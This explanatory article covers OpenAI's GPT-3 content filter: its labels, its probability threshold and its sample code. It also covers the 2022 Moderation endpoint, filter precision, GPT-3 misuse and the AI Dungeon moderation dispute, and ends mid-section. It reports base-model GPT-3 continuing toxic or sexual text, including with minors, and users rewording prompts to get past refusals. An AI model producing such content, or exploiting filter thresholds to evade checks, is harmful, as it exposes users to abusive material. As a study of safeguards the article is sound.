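# OpenAI's GPT-3 Content Filter and the 2022 Moderation Endpoint

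## What were these tools, and why did GPT-3 need them?

The content filter and the Moderation endpoint are text classifiers that OpenAI built to catch harmful text in a language model's input or output. The content filter dates from the early years of GPT-3, which OpenAI began selling access to in 2020, and it classified text as safe, sensitive or unsafe. The Moderation endpoint, released in August 2022, gives a text separate scores for several kinds of undesired content, such as hate or self-harm, and developers still use its later versions. Both are external filters, meaning they are separate from the model that generates the text. GPT-3 needed a filter because OpenAI had trained it to continue text but not to decline anything.

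### A model that continues any text

In June 2020 OpenAI opened an API, an interface that lets customers' programs send requests to OpenAI's computers and get results back. OpenAI (2020) described the service as "text in, text out". The program sends text, called the prompt, and the API returns a completion, which is more text meant to match the prompt's pattern. A customer who wanted translations would write a few English sentences with their French versions, add one more English sentence, and let the model supply the French. A customer who wanted a chatbot would write the opening of a conversation. The API began as a private beta, and its first users included companies such as Quizlet and Reddit.

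The model behind the interface had 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), ten times more than any earlier model of its type, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020). OpenAI trained it on web pages, books and Wikipedia to predict the next piece of text. It was a base model, meaning it had no further training on how to behave. Brown and colleagues got it to translate, answer questions and do simple arithmetic purely by writing prompts that the right answer would naturally follow.

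That flexibility also let GPT-3 continue harmful text. Given the title and first two sentences of a hateful pamphlet, it would probably write more of the pamphlet, because that is what usually follows such an opening on the web. GPT-3 could produce a refusal, since its training text contained plenty of people objecting to things, but only where the prompt made an objection likely. A user who did not like the objection could reword the prompt. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) explains that predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. The paper addressed this by training GPT-3 further on human demonstrations and preferences, but in 2020 OpenAI's customers had the base model, which lacked that training.

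GPT-3 could also produce hateful text from harmless prompts. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) tested the 175-billion-parameter model through OpenAI's API. They took sentences from web text, cut each one in half, and had the model continue the first half 25 times, for up to 20 tokens each time. They scored every continuation with Perspective, a widely used commercial classifier that estimates the probability that a comment is toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make people leave a discussion. They counted a score of 0.5 or more as toxic. The chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 was 0.87 when the opening was toxic and 0.50 when it was harmless.

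The 0.50 is a chance over 25 attempts, so the average risk for a single continuation is roughly 3% or more. The scoring was also rough. On 100 texts by GPT-2, GPT-3's smaller predecessor, the researchers' own judgements correlated with Perspective's scores at only 0.65. Even so, a few per cent is a lot for a product that writes thousands of texts a day for people who didn't ask for anything nasty.

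Toxic prompts tend to make a language model's output more toxic. *GLaM* (2021), which describes a large language model from Google, reports that the toxicity of the model's continuations closely followed the toxicity of its prompts. By contrast, in the human-written sentences that Gehman and colleagues collected, the toxicity of the two halves is very slightly anti-correlated, so a writer who is offensive in one half of a sentence is usually not offensive in the other.

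Brown and colleagues had warned of part of this before the API opened, writing that "internet-trained models have internet-scale biases". In their tests, words such as "violent" and "terrorism" appeared more often in GPT-3's text about Islam than in its text about other religions. A prominent outside complaint came in July 2020, within weeks of the launch, when Jerome Pesenti, then head of AI at Facebook, tweeted about an app that used GPT-3 to write tweets from a single word. He had entered "Jews", "black", "women" and "holocaust", and he called the model unsafe because of the results. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm from AI systems, includes his tweet. Axios' *The continuing problem of AI bias* (2020) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that he shared the concern and that OpenAI had introduced a toxicity filter, on by default. It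 is unclear whether that was already the three-label content filter.

### Where a classifier can sit

*Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues, 2021) summarises an October 2020 workshop on GPT-3. Its list of possible remedies includes a separate filtering model and fine-tuning (further training) on text with the desired properties. A filter is practical because a company can build, test and replace it without changing the large model.

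The simplest filter is a list of forbidden words, but it has little effect. When Gehman and colleagues gave GPT-2 harmless openings, blocking a list of slurs and swearwords lowered the chance of at least one toxic continuation from 0.48 to 0.43. Further training on non-toxic text lowered it to 0.23. Catching the rest requires a tool that takes whole sentences into account, such as a classifier, which is a program that assigns a text to a class such as "hateful" or "not hateful". Developers train it on examples that people have labelled, and it then estimates the labels for new texts.

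A developer can run the classifier on the user's input, on the model's output, or on both. An input check runs before the model writes anything, so a blocked request uses very little computation. But it doesn't help with the harmless openings in Gehman and colleagues' test, which contain nothing to flag. An output check covers that case because it applies to the text the user would see. However, it lacks the context of the input, so it may pass "Yes, all of them" even when the question makes that answer harmful. Running both checks reduces both problems but creates two opportunities to block something harmless.

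OpenAI's first advice concerned the model's output. Its content filter documentation recommended that developers generally not show flagged completions to users, as quoted in a reply to Cosmin in the OpenAI developer forum thread *Other languages and unsafe completions*. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang et al., 2023), the paper on the classifier behind the Moderation endpoint, covers both input and output. OpenAI's current guide describes how developers can request scores for both along with the generated text.

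One reason OpenAI gave in 2020 for selling access to GPT-3 through an API, instead of publishing the model for anyone to download, was that an API made it easier to respond to misuse. Someone with a private copy of the model could have left out the content filter, but with an API, OpenAI could review an application before it went live and cut off a customer whose safeguards were too weak. OpenAI's list of safeguards included content filtration, human review, limits on length and restrictions on who could use an application.

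### How to tell whether a filter is any good

Most classifiers of this sort return a score, commonly between 0 and 1, and somebody has to choose the threshold, which is the score at which to act. Gehman and colleagues used 0.5. A filter with a lower threshold flags more of the hateful text but also more of the harmless text. Harmless text that the filter flags is a false positive, and undesired text that it misses is a false negative. Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other, and only a better classifier reduces both. OpenAI has generally leaned towards false positives. *Why are Playground outputs misclassified as unsafe?*, a help page about the company's website for trying out models, says that some safe outputs will be misclassified so that fewer harmful ones are missed.

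Precision and recall measure how well a filter performs at a given threshold. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are undesired, and recall is the share of undesired texts that the filter flags. A filter can get perfect recall by flagging everything, but its precision would be very low. If it flagged only the most blatant text in a million, its precision would probably be perfect, but it would be useless because it would miss all the other undesired texts.

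Precision and recall both change with the threshold, so researchers often want a single number for the whole classifier. Markov and colleagues use AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall at each threshold. A perfect classifier scores 1. A classifier that assigns scores at random has an AUPRC about equal to the share of undesired text in the test set, because its precision is about equal to that share at any threshold. An AUPRC of 0.5 is therefore no better than chance on a test set that is half hateful, but far better than chance where one text in several hundred is hateful. For the same reason, AUPRC figures from different test sets are hard to compare.

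### Most alarms can be false even when the filter is good

Undesired text is rare in ordinary use, which lowers a filter's precision more than most people expect. When Markov and colleagues randomly sampled OpenAI's production traffic, 0.17% of the texts were hateful. Suppose a filter receives 100,000 texts with that share of hate, catches 90% of the hateful ones, and wrongly flags 1% of the others. The 90% and 1% are invented for illustration.

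| | Hateful | Not hateful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 153 | 998 | 1,151 |
| Not flagged | 17 | 98,832 | 98,849 |
| Total | 170 | 99,830 | 100,000 |

The filter finds 153 of the 170 hateful texts and wrongly flags about 998 harmless ones. Its recall is 90%, but its precision is about 13%, so roughly seven out of eight flags are mistakes. Precision is low because hateful texts are rare, not really because the filter is faulty. One per cent of the many harmless texts is more than 90% of the few hateful ones.

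Accuracy, the share of all texts that the filter classifies correctly, hides the problem. This filter is right about 99.0% of the time, but a filter that never flags anything would score higher, at 99.83%. Markov and colleagues had the same problem when they checked the work of their human labellers. Agreement between labeller and auditor could be arbitrarily high because nearly every text was harmless and both labelled it that way.

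A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more hateful texts. If false alarms fell to 0.1% of harmless texts and the filter caught only 60% of hateful ones (invented figures again), it would flag 102 hateful texts and about 100 harmless ones. Precision would rise to about 50%, but 68 hateful texts would get through instead of 17. The better setting depends on what happens after a flag. A false alarm causes only a short delay if the application just generates another completion, but if it suspends the user's account, the looser setting's seven wrong flags in eight would be intolerable.

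Precision also depends on how common the target content is. About 3.4% of OpenAI's randomly sampled texts had some undesired label, such as hate, sexual content or violence. With the original hypothetical error rates, a filter for all the undesired categories together would have a precision of about 76%. So a developer can't assume that a precision figure from one product applies to another, or that one from a test set rich in hateful examples applies to live traffic. The 0.17% figure for hate is also uncertain, because it comes from an experiment in which people labelled about 2,000 randomly chosen texts in each of three rounds and found about ten hateful texts at most. The true rate could easily have been half or double that, though the point about false alarms would hold either way.

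### From 2020 to the present

OpenAI launched the API in June 2020, had a toxicity filter running by late July, and by September listed content filtration among the safeguards it looked for in customers' applications. The three-label content filter served GPT-3 developers during this period. According to TechCentral.ie's *Greg Brockman, OpenAI*, the API's default models changed in early 2022 from plain GPT-3 to InstructGPT, the versions that Ouyang and colleagues had trained on human feedback. The default was therefore no longer a pure base model when *New and improved content moderation tooling* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) announced the Moderation endpoint on 10 August 2022. The endpoint was free for checking content from OpenAI's API. ChatGPT came out that November. OpenAI had tried to train it to refuse inappropriate requests, and also used the Moderation endpoint to warn about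 or block some unsafe content. In September 2024 OpenAI put a new model behind the endpoint, based on GPT-4o and able to score images as well as text (OpenAI, *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*, 2024). OpenAI's documentation lists no later dated version.

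## How did the GPT-3 content filter decide what was unsafe?

The content filter was a language model that OpenAI had fine-tuned to label text as 0 (safe), 1 (sensitive) or 2 (unsafe). If it returned a 2, the developer who had sent the text also had to check that label's probability, and treat the text as unsafe only if the probability was at least about 70%.

OpenAI described the procedure on a documentation page, which a Japanese translator reproduced in English and Japanese in *OpenAI API ドキュメント 日本語訳* ("Japanese translation of the OpenAI API documentation"). The copy lists a GPT-3 model that OpenAI released in late November 2022, so it dates from near the end of the filter's use.

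### What the labels covered

OpenAI defined label 0 only as "safe". Label 1 was for text that might touch on a sensitive topic, such as politics, religion, or a protected class like race or nationality. Label 2 was for profanity, prejudiced or hateful language, text that might be "NSFW" (not safe for work, which usually means sexual), and harmful portrayals of particular groups or people.

Label 1 therefore depended mostly on the subject. A neutral sentence about a mosque's opening hours might get a 1, while an insult aimed at its congregation should get a 2. But a stray swearword also got a 2, so developers couldn't tell from the label whether the filter had found swearing or racial hatred. An application that allowed swearing but not racial hatred needed another tool.

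The labels also covered less than OpenAI's rules. OpenAI (2021) listed nine kinds of content that customers must not knowingly generate, including spam, malware and deception, which do not appear in the label definitions. A politely worded phishing email could break the rules and still get a 0. The list also included adult content, which OpenAI prohibited because its system could not reliably distinguish harmful from acceptable use. OpenAI was already testing filters for specific categories with some customers.

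### One token after "Label:"

To get a label, the developer wrapped the text in a fixed template. The template began with the marker that separates documents in GPT-3's training data, followed by the text, a line with two hyphens, and a line with the word "Label:". Packt's *Testing the content filtering process*, part of a 2021 programming book, uses "Are you religious?" as its test text. By OpenAI's definitions, one would expect the model to continue that prompt with a 1. The book calls the model content-filter-alpha-c4, which OpenAI later shortened to content-filter-alpha.

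The developer also had to choose four settings:

- **max_tokens = 1.** This limits the length of the completion. The label is a single token, and without the limit the model would have carried on writing after it.
- **temperature = 0.** At higher temperatures the API picks tokens partly at random. At 0 it picks the most probable one, so the same text nearly always gets the same label.
- **top_p = 0.** This excludes less probable tokens, which has much the same effect.
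- **logprobs = 10.** The API then returns the log-probabilities of the ten most likely tokens, which the developer needs in order to check a 2.

In OpenAI's documentation, the sample command for curl, a common tool for sending web requests, includes only one of the four settings, max_tokens. The API's default temperature was 1, so a developer who copied the command would have got partly random labels and no log-probabilities. The Python sample on the same page includes all four.

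### The check on label 2

A log-probability is the natural logarithm of a probability. A certain outcome has a log-probability of 0, and less likely outcomes have more negative ones. OpenAI set the threshold for label 2 at -0.355, which corresponds to a probability of e^(-0.355), or about 70%. The sample code works as follows:

1. If the most likely token is 0 or 1, that is the final label.
2. If it is 2, with a log-probability of at least -0.355, the final label is 2.
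3. If it is 2 with a lower log-probability, the final label is whichever of 0 and 1 is more likely.

In rarer cases, only one of 0 and 1 is among the ten listed tokens, and the code uses that one. If neither is listed, it keeps the 2. The model could in principle produce any token, so the code treats any output other than 0, 1 or 2 as a 2.

These invented probabilities illustrate the rule:

| Probability of 0 | Probability of 1 | Probability of 2 | Final label |
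|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 72% | 2 (unsafe) |
| 10% | 25% | 65% | 1 (sensitive) |
| 20% | 15% | 65% | 0 (safe) |
| 45% | 15% | 40% | 0 (safe) |

In the third row, "unsafe" is more than three times as probable as "safe", but the final label is still "safe". So a small drop in the probability of "unsafe" could change a text's label from "unsafe" directly to "safe", skipping "sensitive".

Apart from the rare cases, a developer who blocked only label 2 would block text when the probability of a 2 was at least 70%, since the choice between 0 and 1 made no difference. The first version in *Content-Filter JS code*, a forum thread where developers translated OpenAI's Python sample into JavaScript, works this way and returns only whether the text is acceptable. Another version in the thread has a bug that turns a doubtful 2 into a 1 even when 0 is more likely. The bug would affect only an application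 that handled sensitive text differently from safe text.

OpenAI wrote that it had built the filter to err on the side of caution, but the threshold made the filter more lenient, since its main effect was to discard some of the 2s. According to a comment in the sample code, the threshold separated 2s that were likely to be real from false positives. These could both be true if the model assigned too many 2s and the threshold removed some of the excess.

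The 70% is the model's own estimate. The share of such texts that were really unsafe could differ, depending on how common unsafe text was in the application's traffic. OpenAI did not publish the data behind the threshold. The threshold was already -0.355 in July 2021, when robgon-art (2021) posted a copy of the code in *Get warning level of text from GPT-3*, and it was the same in late 2022. Developers could set their own threshold, though OpenAI advised against it.

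Some people used the filter on human-written text. *ProdRev* (2025) describes a system that analyses product reviews with GPT models. The system applies OpenAI's rule to public reviews and discards those with a confirmed label of 2. The stated aim is to check that the reviews are ethically, politically and religiously safe, but political and religious text normally falls under label 1, which the system keeps.

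### A list of animals just over the line

The threshold confused people. In the forum thread *Content filter and logprobs labelling a bunch of animal names output as unsafe*, for example, Osho had used GPT-3 to generate a list that began with bee, mouse and duck. The filter returned a 2 with a log-probability of -0.35437, which is a probability of 70.16%. The threshold is 70.12%, so the list counted as unsafe by 0.04 percentage points. OpenAI warned that its models' outputs could vary slightly even at temperature 0, so the list might not have counted as unsafe on a second attempt.

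Osho's list was harmless, but OpenAI's documentation warned that the filter made more mistakes on text with many line breaks, unusual formatting or repeated words. The list had broken numbering, included "mouse" and "dog" twice each, and ended with a claim about Japanese vocabulary. It also contained "cockroach" and "gorilla", which people sometimes use as insults. Nobody in the thread established which of these features mattered.

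The replies disagreed about whether text was safe to show when the log-probability was above the threshold or below it. One, apparently from Joey, who answered questions for OpenAI on the forum, told Osho that the list was "good to go" because -0.35437 was greater than -0.355. This was wrong, as Osho suspected after rereading the sample code. A later reply explained that a log-probability closer to 0 means a higher probability of the unsafe label. Joey stated the rule correctly in his answer to Cosmin, saying that a developer could show a text labelled 2 if the log-probability was below -0.355.

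OpenAI's instruction to "accept" a label of 2 above the threshold was part of the trouble. Osho asked whether this meant accepting the label or the text, and it meant the label. A developer who accepted the text instead would have shown users the completions most likely to be unsafe and blocked only the less certain ones.

### A separate request, and a duty to block

A developer's program had to request a completion from GPT-3, send it to the filter in a second request, and then decide what to do, because the filter did not run automatically. In *How to implement content filter*, a developer posts a request for a blog introduction, with a limit of 150 tokens and a temperature of 0.7, and asks what to add to it. Adding a line to that request would not have worked, because the filter was a different model with different settings.

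In *Applying the content filter*, a self-described non-technical founder asked whether requiring max_tokens to be 1 meant the application could return only one word. The limit applied only to the filter's reply, so the application could return as many words as the developer liked.

In its *Sharing & publication policy*, OpenAI reminded users that they were dealing with "the raw model" and that it did not filter out biased or negative responses. OpenAI's Playground website did display its own warnings, which is how Cosmin came across the filter. Those warnings may be why *A Survey on GPT-3* (2022) describes the filter as constantly screening GPT-3's output. But a customer's application screened output only if the developer had programmed it to.

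OpenAI did not charge for the filter, and it required at least some applications to use it. The founder quotes the rule as "Implement the Content Filter to prevent Unsafe (CF=2) completions" and mentions that exceptions were possible, but it is unclear which applications qualified. The documentation gave milder, general advice against showing such completions. Neither the rule nor the documentation required developers to block text labeled 1, and Joey told Cosmin that developers could show it to users.

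OpenAI suggested two ways to handle a blocked completion. The application could tell the user that it was unable to return the text and suggest a different input, or it could use the same prompt to generate another completion, which might be safer. Retrying is convenient, but each new attempt is another chance for the filter to miss something unsafe.

### False alarms and missing figures

Cosmin complained that the Playground had flagged a harmless Romanian text. He pointed out that "cum", an ordinary Romanian word for "how", is sexual slang in English, but he did not show that this word had caused the flag. Joey replied that the API worked best in English and invited him to report mistakes through the Playground.

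In another case, described in *A Survey on GPT-3*, the researcher Gero found that a positive statement containing the word "lesbian" produced an unsafe warning. By OpenAI's definitions, a positive mention of a protected class should have scored 1 at most.

OpenAI acknowledged other weaknesses. The filter did worse on fiction, poetry and code, a drawback for products such as the text-adventure game AI Dungeon. It also had no information about events after 2019, so it was likely to miss harmful text that depended on them. For example, it might have missed a new insult from the COVID-19 pandemic. OpenAI did not offer to fine-tune the filter for individual projects, but it asked developers to send in texts that the filter had unexpectedly flagged.

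The handful of forum reports can't establish how often the filter was wrong, because people post when a tool surprises them. Almost all of the reports concern false positives, since a developer may never notice a false negative.

OpenAI appears never to have published figures that would show how accurate the filter was. In *How does the content filter work?*, Giada asked whether the filter used a blacklist or sentiment analysis, whether people were involved, and how often its results matched users' feedback. Joey answered only that it had three labels and leaned towards caution, and that OpenAI would add more specific answers to the documentation if they became available. In their announcement of the Moderation endpoint, Markov and colleagues called it "faster and more accurate" but gave no figure for the old filter.

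Developers who wanted to measure the filter had to find their own test material. In *Best practices for testing offensive topics*, several asked for a standard set of prompts, partly to spare their staff from writing bigoted ones. Someone apparently from OpenAI replied that there was no such list, and suggested questions about politicians and religion, text copied from erotic fiction sites or white nationalist forums, and the *RealToxicityPrompts* paper by Gehman and colleagues.

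### The filter's withdrawal

OpenAI released the filter's replacement, the Moderation endpoint, before removing the filter. More than three months after that release, the documentation still contained full instructions for the filter, under a notice recommending the new endpoint.

OpenAI had deprecated the content filter by late 2022 and probably shut it off some time after ChatGPT's launch that November, but it does not appear to have announced a shut-off date. The evidence comes from *Moderation Endpoint vs Content Filter alpha*, a forum thread from after the launch. In the first post, a developer says the new endpoint was too lenient and the old filter had correctly returned a 2. Another participant describes the filter as "still there, although deprecated", meaning that OpenAI discouraged its use, but a further reply reports that content-filter-alpha was missing from the list of models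 and that calling it produced an error.

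## What did two years of GPT-3 misuse teach OpenAI?

Between 2020 and 2022, OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-3 included the content filter, reviews of applications before launch, limits on how much text applications could produce, and a waitlist for new developers. OpenAI had designed many of these safeguards with disinformation in mind. It then caught people advertising dubious medical products and acting out racist fantasies, and found that one of its best-known customers was generating sexual stories about children. To deal with such cases, OpenAI needed to distinguish between kinds of harmful text, which the three-label filter could not do.

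### Controls on who could build what

The API had a waitlist for almost a year and a half. Developers who got access could experiment, but OpenAI had to approve an application before it went live. OpenAI asked who would use the application, how risky it was, and how the developer planned to deal with misuse. It also asked how open-ended the application was, because a product that lets anyone type any prompt and get back a lot of text is especially easy to misuse. A tool that only writes spreadsheet formulas is much harder to use for harassment. According to Packt's *Exploring GPT-3*, OpenAI also asked for the developer's LinkedIn profile, a video of the product and the plans for growth.

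OpenAI's written guidelines set limits for different types of application. A participant in the forum thread *Content Completer requirements library* quotes a rule against tools that let users generate more than about two sentences, or 30 tokens, on a topic of their choosing. OpenAI sometimes approved summarisers if the input was at most a paragraph (150 tokens) and the content filter blocked anything unsafe, according to a rule a developer quotes in *Confused with the use case guideline*. Chatbots needed a clear business purpose or value to the user, according to a reply in *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots*. OpenAI clarified in February 2021 that it did not permit generators of tweets or Instagram posts, according to the changelog in its *Usage policies* (2026).

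OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021) reports that by March 2021 more than 300 applications were using GPT-3 and the API was producing an average of 4.5 billion words a day. Reading one day's output would have taken about 37,500 people, each reading 250 words a minute for eight hours. OpenAI could review the applications by hand but not all their output, so it also required developers to take precautions, such as limiting how many requests a user could make in a given time, verifying users, or having a person check the output.

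Developers complained that OpenAI applied the rules unevenly. On the forum, jan.buzan.1997 objected that Conversion.ai had bought Shortly and, with it, permission to generate passages longer than 150 tokens. A participant from a health start-up said that guideline changes had ruled out more than 80% of its potential uses for GPT-3. Another participant claimed that Copy.ai wasn't running the content filter at all, which nobody in the thread confirmed. A reply that appears to come from OpenAI's staff acknowledged the disparity and offered some flexibility on token limits where developers had other safeguards. One developer defended the rules, saying that working within them had improved his product.

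### The misuse OpenAI expected and the misuse it caught

OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (March 2022) describes how the company's expectations changed. Its guidelines and detection systems at first targeted risks that researchers had predicted, such as misleading political content from GPT-3 and malware from Codex, a model for writing code. The company had focused especially on influence operations, organised and usually covert attempts to sway public opinion.

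Outside research supported the concern. VentureBeat's *OpenAI makes GPT-3 generally available through its API* reports that Georgetown University researchers used GPT-3 to write misleading tweets and news stories. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that it could write text capable of drawing people into far-right extremism. These experiments demonstrated the model's abilities but couldn't show how paying customers would use it.

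By March 2022 OpenAI had "detected and stopped hundreds of actors" trying to misuse GPT-3, for a much wider range of purposes than disinformation. Its examples were spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. OpenAI had either not anticipated such uses or not expected them to be so common, and it admitted that it had sometimes been slow to act where it had no clear policy. Neither example depends on GPT-3 being unusually persuasive, because a spammer wants cheap text in bulk and someone acting out a racist fantasy may not be trying to convince anybody.

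OpenAI originally limited the length of GPT-3's outputs because people in earlier influence operations had written long misleading articles by hand, so it saw long text as the danger. It later ran a pilot study of longer outputs and found that the limits "had little effect on policy violations". That is plausible, because a threat, a slur or an advertisement for a fake cure fits into two sentences. Gehman and colleagues had generated toxic text with GPT-3 in 20 tokens or fewer. A determined user could also generate a long article in short pieces.

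OpenAI came to believe short posts that spread or promote misleading content might be the greater risk. In January 2022 it simplified its rules for copywriting and article-writing tools, perhaps partly because of the pilot.

The evidence behind these lessons is thin. OpenAI gave no violation rates for the pilot, and it had worked on long text with only a small number of customers, who may have been more careful than average. It also did not break down the hundreds of actors by type of misuse, so readers cannot tell how common medical spam was compared with disinformation. Competent influence operations would also try to avoid detection, so their rarity among the cases OpenAI caught is weak evidence that they were rare overall.

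### AI Dungeon

*AI Dungeon* is a text adventure game from Latitude, a Utah start-up. The player types an action, and a language model writes what happens next. Latitude launched the game with GPT-2 in December 2019, and it had 100,000 players within a week, according to Utah Business. In July 2020, Latitude added a version of GPT-3 that it had fine-tuned on the game's data.

Latitude's game was unusually open-ended, yet OpenAI exempted the company from the filters it required most customers to use, according to Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021). Latitude had a "safe mode" that screened out suggestions containing certain words, but players could switch it off. In the game's first months, before it used GPT-3, players had reported that it sometimes wrote children into sexual scenes. When a reporter for Utah Business turned safe mode off, her story about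 a princess rescuing a kingdom quickly became graphic. Nick Walton, Latitude's chief executive, told her in February 2021 that the company preferred to help players avoid unwanted content rather than police their stories.

OpenAI and Latitude give different accounts of what happened next. OpenAI told Wired that in April 2021 a new monitoring system had detected players typing words that led the game to generate sexual encounters involving children, and that it had asked Latitude to act immediately. In AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*, Latitude writes that it learned in early 2021 that players were publishing such stories, and that it started the conversation with OpenAI. Both accounts could be true if Latitude first noticed the published stories and OpenAI's monitoring later found more. Latitude also writes that OpenAI changed its policy to prohibit this content, while Utah Business reports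 that the content already violated OpenAI's terms.

Nobody at either company defended the stories. "Content moderation decisions are difficult in some cases, but not this one," Altman told Wired. The hard part was detecting the stories without blocking much else.

According to AI Dungeon, Latitude had to choose between adopting OpenAI's filters and building its own in a very short time. It considered OpenAI's filters too restrictive because they did not allow sex or fantasy violence, which are common in adventure games. If these filters were the three-label filter, the complaint fits OpenAI's definitions, since sexual text could be labelled unsafe whether it involved adults or children. A player who had discovered a security flaw in the game analysed 188,000 adventures and found sexually explicit words in 31%. With a single label for all unsafe text, Latitude could not have blocked sexual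 stories about children without also blocking many about adults.

Latitude chose to build its own filter and switched it on as a test on 26 April 2021, without telling players. Some began getting the error message "The AI doesn't know what to say". The next day Latitude explained that the test was meant to stop sexual content involving minors, but by then players had found that mentioning an "8-year-old laptop" could trigger it. In Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica*, a player whose character was a mother describes being unable to hug her children goodbye before work. Other players posted examples of text the filter should have caught but missed.

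Latitude did not explain exactly how the filter worked. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* calls it a blocklist, which would explain the laptop, but Latitude's statement refers to content flagged by a "model". Either way, the filter seems to have reacted to mentions of ages and children while giving too little weight to the rest of the sentence.

A false positive could have serious consequences for a player. Latitude's staff read private stories that the filter had flagged, and if a flag looked correct, they might then read the player's other stories. Latitude writes that OpenAI's requirements forced it to review stories by hand. One player told Vice that he used the game to explore sexual fantasies he could not share with his wife. Another used it to deal with her own experience of child sexual assault. The first version of the filter also banned people automatically, and Latitude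 later admitted that some of those bans were mistakes.

Some of the banned players had not written the offending text. Players found unsafe material in Latitude's fine-tuning data, and Latitude removed it and trained a new model. The game kept producing unsafe text, so Latitude concluded that OpenAI's base model had also learned from unsafe data. OpenAI, which had first treated GPT-3 as an internal research project, partly corroborated this by acknowledging that it had filtered toxic training data less aggressively than it might have.

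The design of the game made it hard to assign blame. On each turn, the language model takes the story so far as input, including text it wrote earlier. A filter that examines this input cannot tell from the words alone whether the player or the model wrote them. An anonymous commenter under Techdirt's article claims that players received automatic bans for sending the model's own text back to it.

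In May 2021, about 100 excerpts from AI Dungeon players' stories leaked onto the message board 4chan. OpenAI traced them to a contractor at Taskup, a company its data-labelling vendor was using. According to *Taskup Data Incident*, an account by AI Dungeon's developer, Latitude, the contractor was labelling text so that OpenAI could learn to identify sexual content involving children, and OpenAI had shared the stories without Latitude's knowledge or permission. If that is right, OpenAI was already collecting labels for one specific kind of harm more than a year before it released the Moderation endpoint.

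Within about a week of the April test of Latitude's homemade filter, an OpenAI spokesperson told Wired that Latitude now had to use OpenAI's filtering technology. For a time, players could not continue if their input triggered OpenAI's filter. In mid-August, according to a Latitude announcement quoted by Techdirt, the companies agreed that the game would send flagged input to Latitude's own models instead of OpenAI's. Players would be able to continue under Latitude's narrower rules, though replies would be slower. Latitude also stopped reading private stories by hand that month.

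Some players had already left. The game's rating on Google's app store fell from a peak of 4.8 to 2.6, and a rival project called NovelAI gained more than 6,000 members on its chat server within days, according to Utah Business. NovelAI used GPT-Neo, an open-source model. OpenAI could cut off a customer, but it could not stop that customer's users from moving to a model it did not control. Latitude later changed its main supplier too, and *AI Dungeon* adopted an outside classifier from Hive, with settings for safe, moderate and mature content.

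### Nine kinds of prohibited content

On 18 November 2021 OpenAI removed the waitlist, and developers in supported countries could sign up and start at once. It still reviewed apps before they went live. With the announcement, OpenAI published definitions of the nine kinds of content it prohibited. Four months later it named several classifiers it had built for specific kinds of content. Most of the prohibited kinds that concern hostility, harm or sex had a matching classifier.

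| Prohibited in November 2021 | What it covered | Classifier named in March 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Hate | Expressing or promoting hate based on identity | Yes |
| Harassment | Threatening or bullying an individual | Yes |
| Violence | Glorifying violence or celebrating suffering | Yes |
| Self-harm | Encouraging or depicting suicide, cutting or eating disorders | Yes |
| Adult | Arousing sexual excitement or promoting sexual services, except sex education and wellness | Yes, for erotic content |
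| Political | Campaigning or trying to influence the political process | No |
| Spam | Unsolicited bulk content | No |
| Deception | False or misleading content, such as fraud | No |
| Malware | Ransomware, keyloggers, viruses and similar software | No |

The classifiers in the March list were examples, so OpenAI may have had others. Still, the split makes sense. A reader can usually recognise a threat or a sexual scene from the text, but can't tell from a single advertisement whether its sender will post it once or a million times. Recognising deception often requires knowing the facts. A hate speech classifier could catch the racist role-play that had surprised OpenAI, but the medical spam called for other methods, such as monitoring how an account behaved.

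OpenAI said it banned adult content because its system could not tell harmful from acceptable use, and it intended to allow acceptable uses in some categories once the system improved. Steven Adler, who led OpenAI's product safety team in 2021, later gave a somewhat different reason in an opinion piece that DT Next reprinted as *Moral hazard*. He writes that the company prohibited erotic uses after months of debate that followed the discovery of the role-playing game's content. The main worry, he says, was users' intense emotional attachment to chatbots, together with a lack of tools for managing erotic use safely. A more accurate text classifier would solve the problem OpenAI described in 2021 but would do little about emotional attachment.

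In October 2025 OpenAI said it would allow erotica in ChatGPT for adults. Altman defended the decision, according to *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). The Decoder reports that OpenAI then postponed the feature indefinitely while it struggled with unreliable age detection and other safety problems.

### From one "unsafe" label to several categories

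The category-specific filters that OpenAI was testing in November 2021 would let it change the rule for one kind of content without loosening the others. They could also suit different products. An adventure game could allow sword fights but block sexual content involving minors, while an application for schools could block both.

OpenAI had also found existing test sets unhelpful for measuring the misuse it was seeing. Some covered only a narrow problem, such as gender bias about occupations, and others grouped everything as "toxicity". They could also miss erotic content, which OpenAI had found to be correlated with misuse. A filter could score well on these tests and still be poor at catching the stories that had caused the trouble at Latitude. OpenAI therefore developed its own measures of toxicity as well as the classifiers in the table, and used the classifiers to remove harmful text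 from later models' training data.

Classifiers of this kind need labelled examples, and the Taskup leak had shown that these could be people's private writing. While expanding its commercial business, OpenAI also contracted workers in Kenya to help build a moderation filter, according to an interview with the journalist Karen Hao in Scientific American's *OpenAI's Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI*. In its March 2022 account, OpenAI called protecting labellers' mental health an industry-wide challenge and warned that filtering training data could itself introduce harmful biases.

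Better automatic detection became more important as OpenAI relaxed its other controls. In October 2022 it stopped making developers wait for approval before launching, and in November it stopped requiring them to register their applications. According to the changelog in its usage policies, it would instead use automated and manual monitoring to find violations. By then it had released the Moderation endpoint, which scored sexual content involving minors separately from other sexual content.

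## What counts as undesired content?

The taxonomy behind the Moderation endpoint, which Markov and colleagues published in 2022, covers five kinds of undesired content: sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. The classifier learned from examples that people labelled using the taxonomy's definitions, so a poor definition would cause wrong flags even if the classifier learned it perfectly.

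### Five categories, three of them with levels

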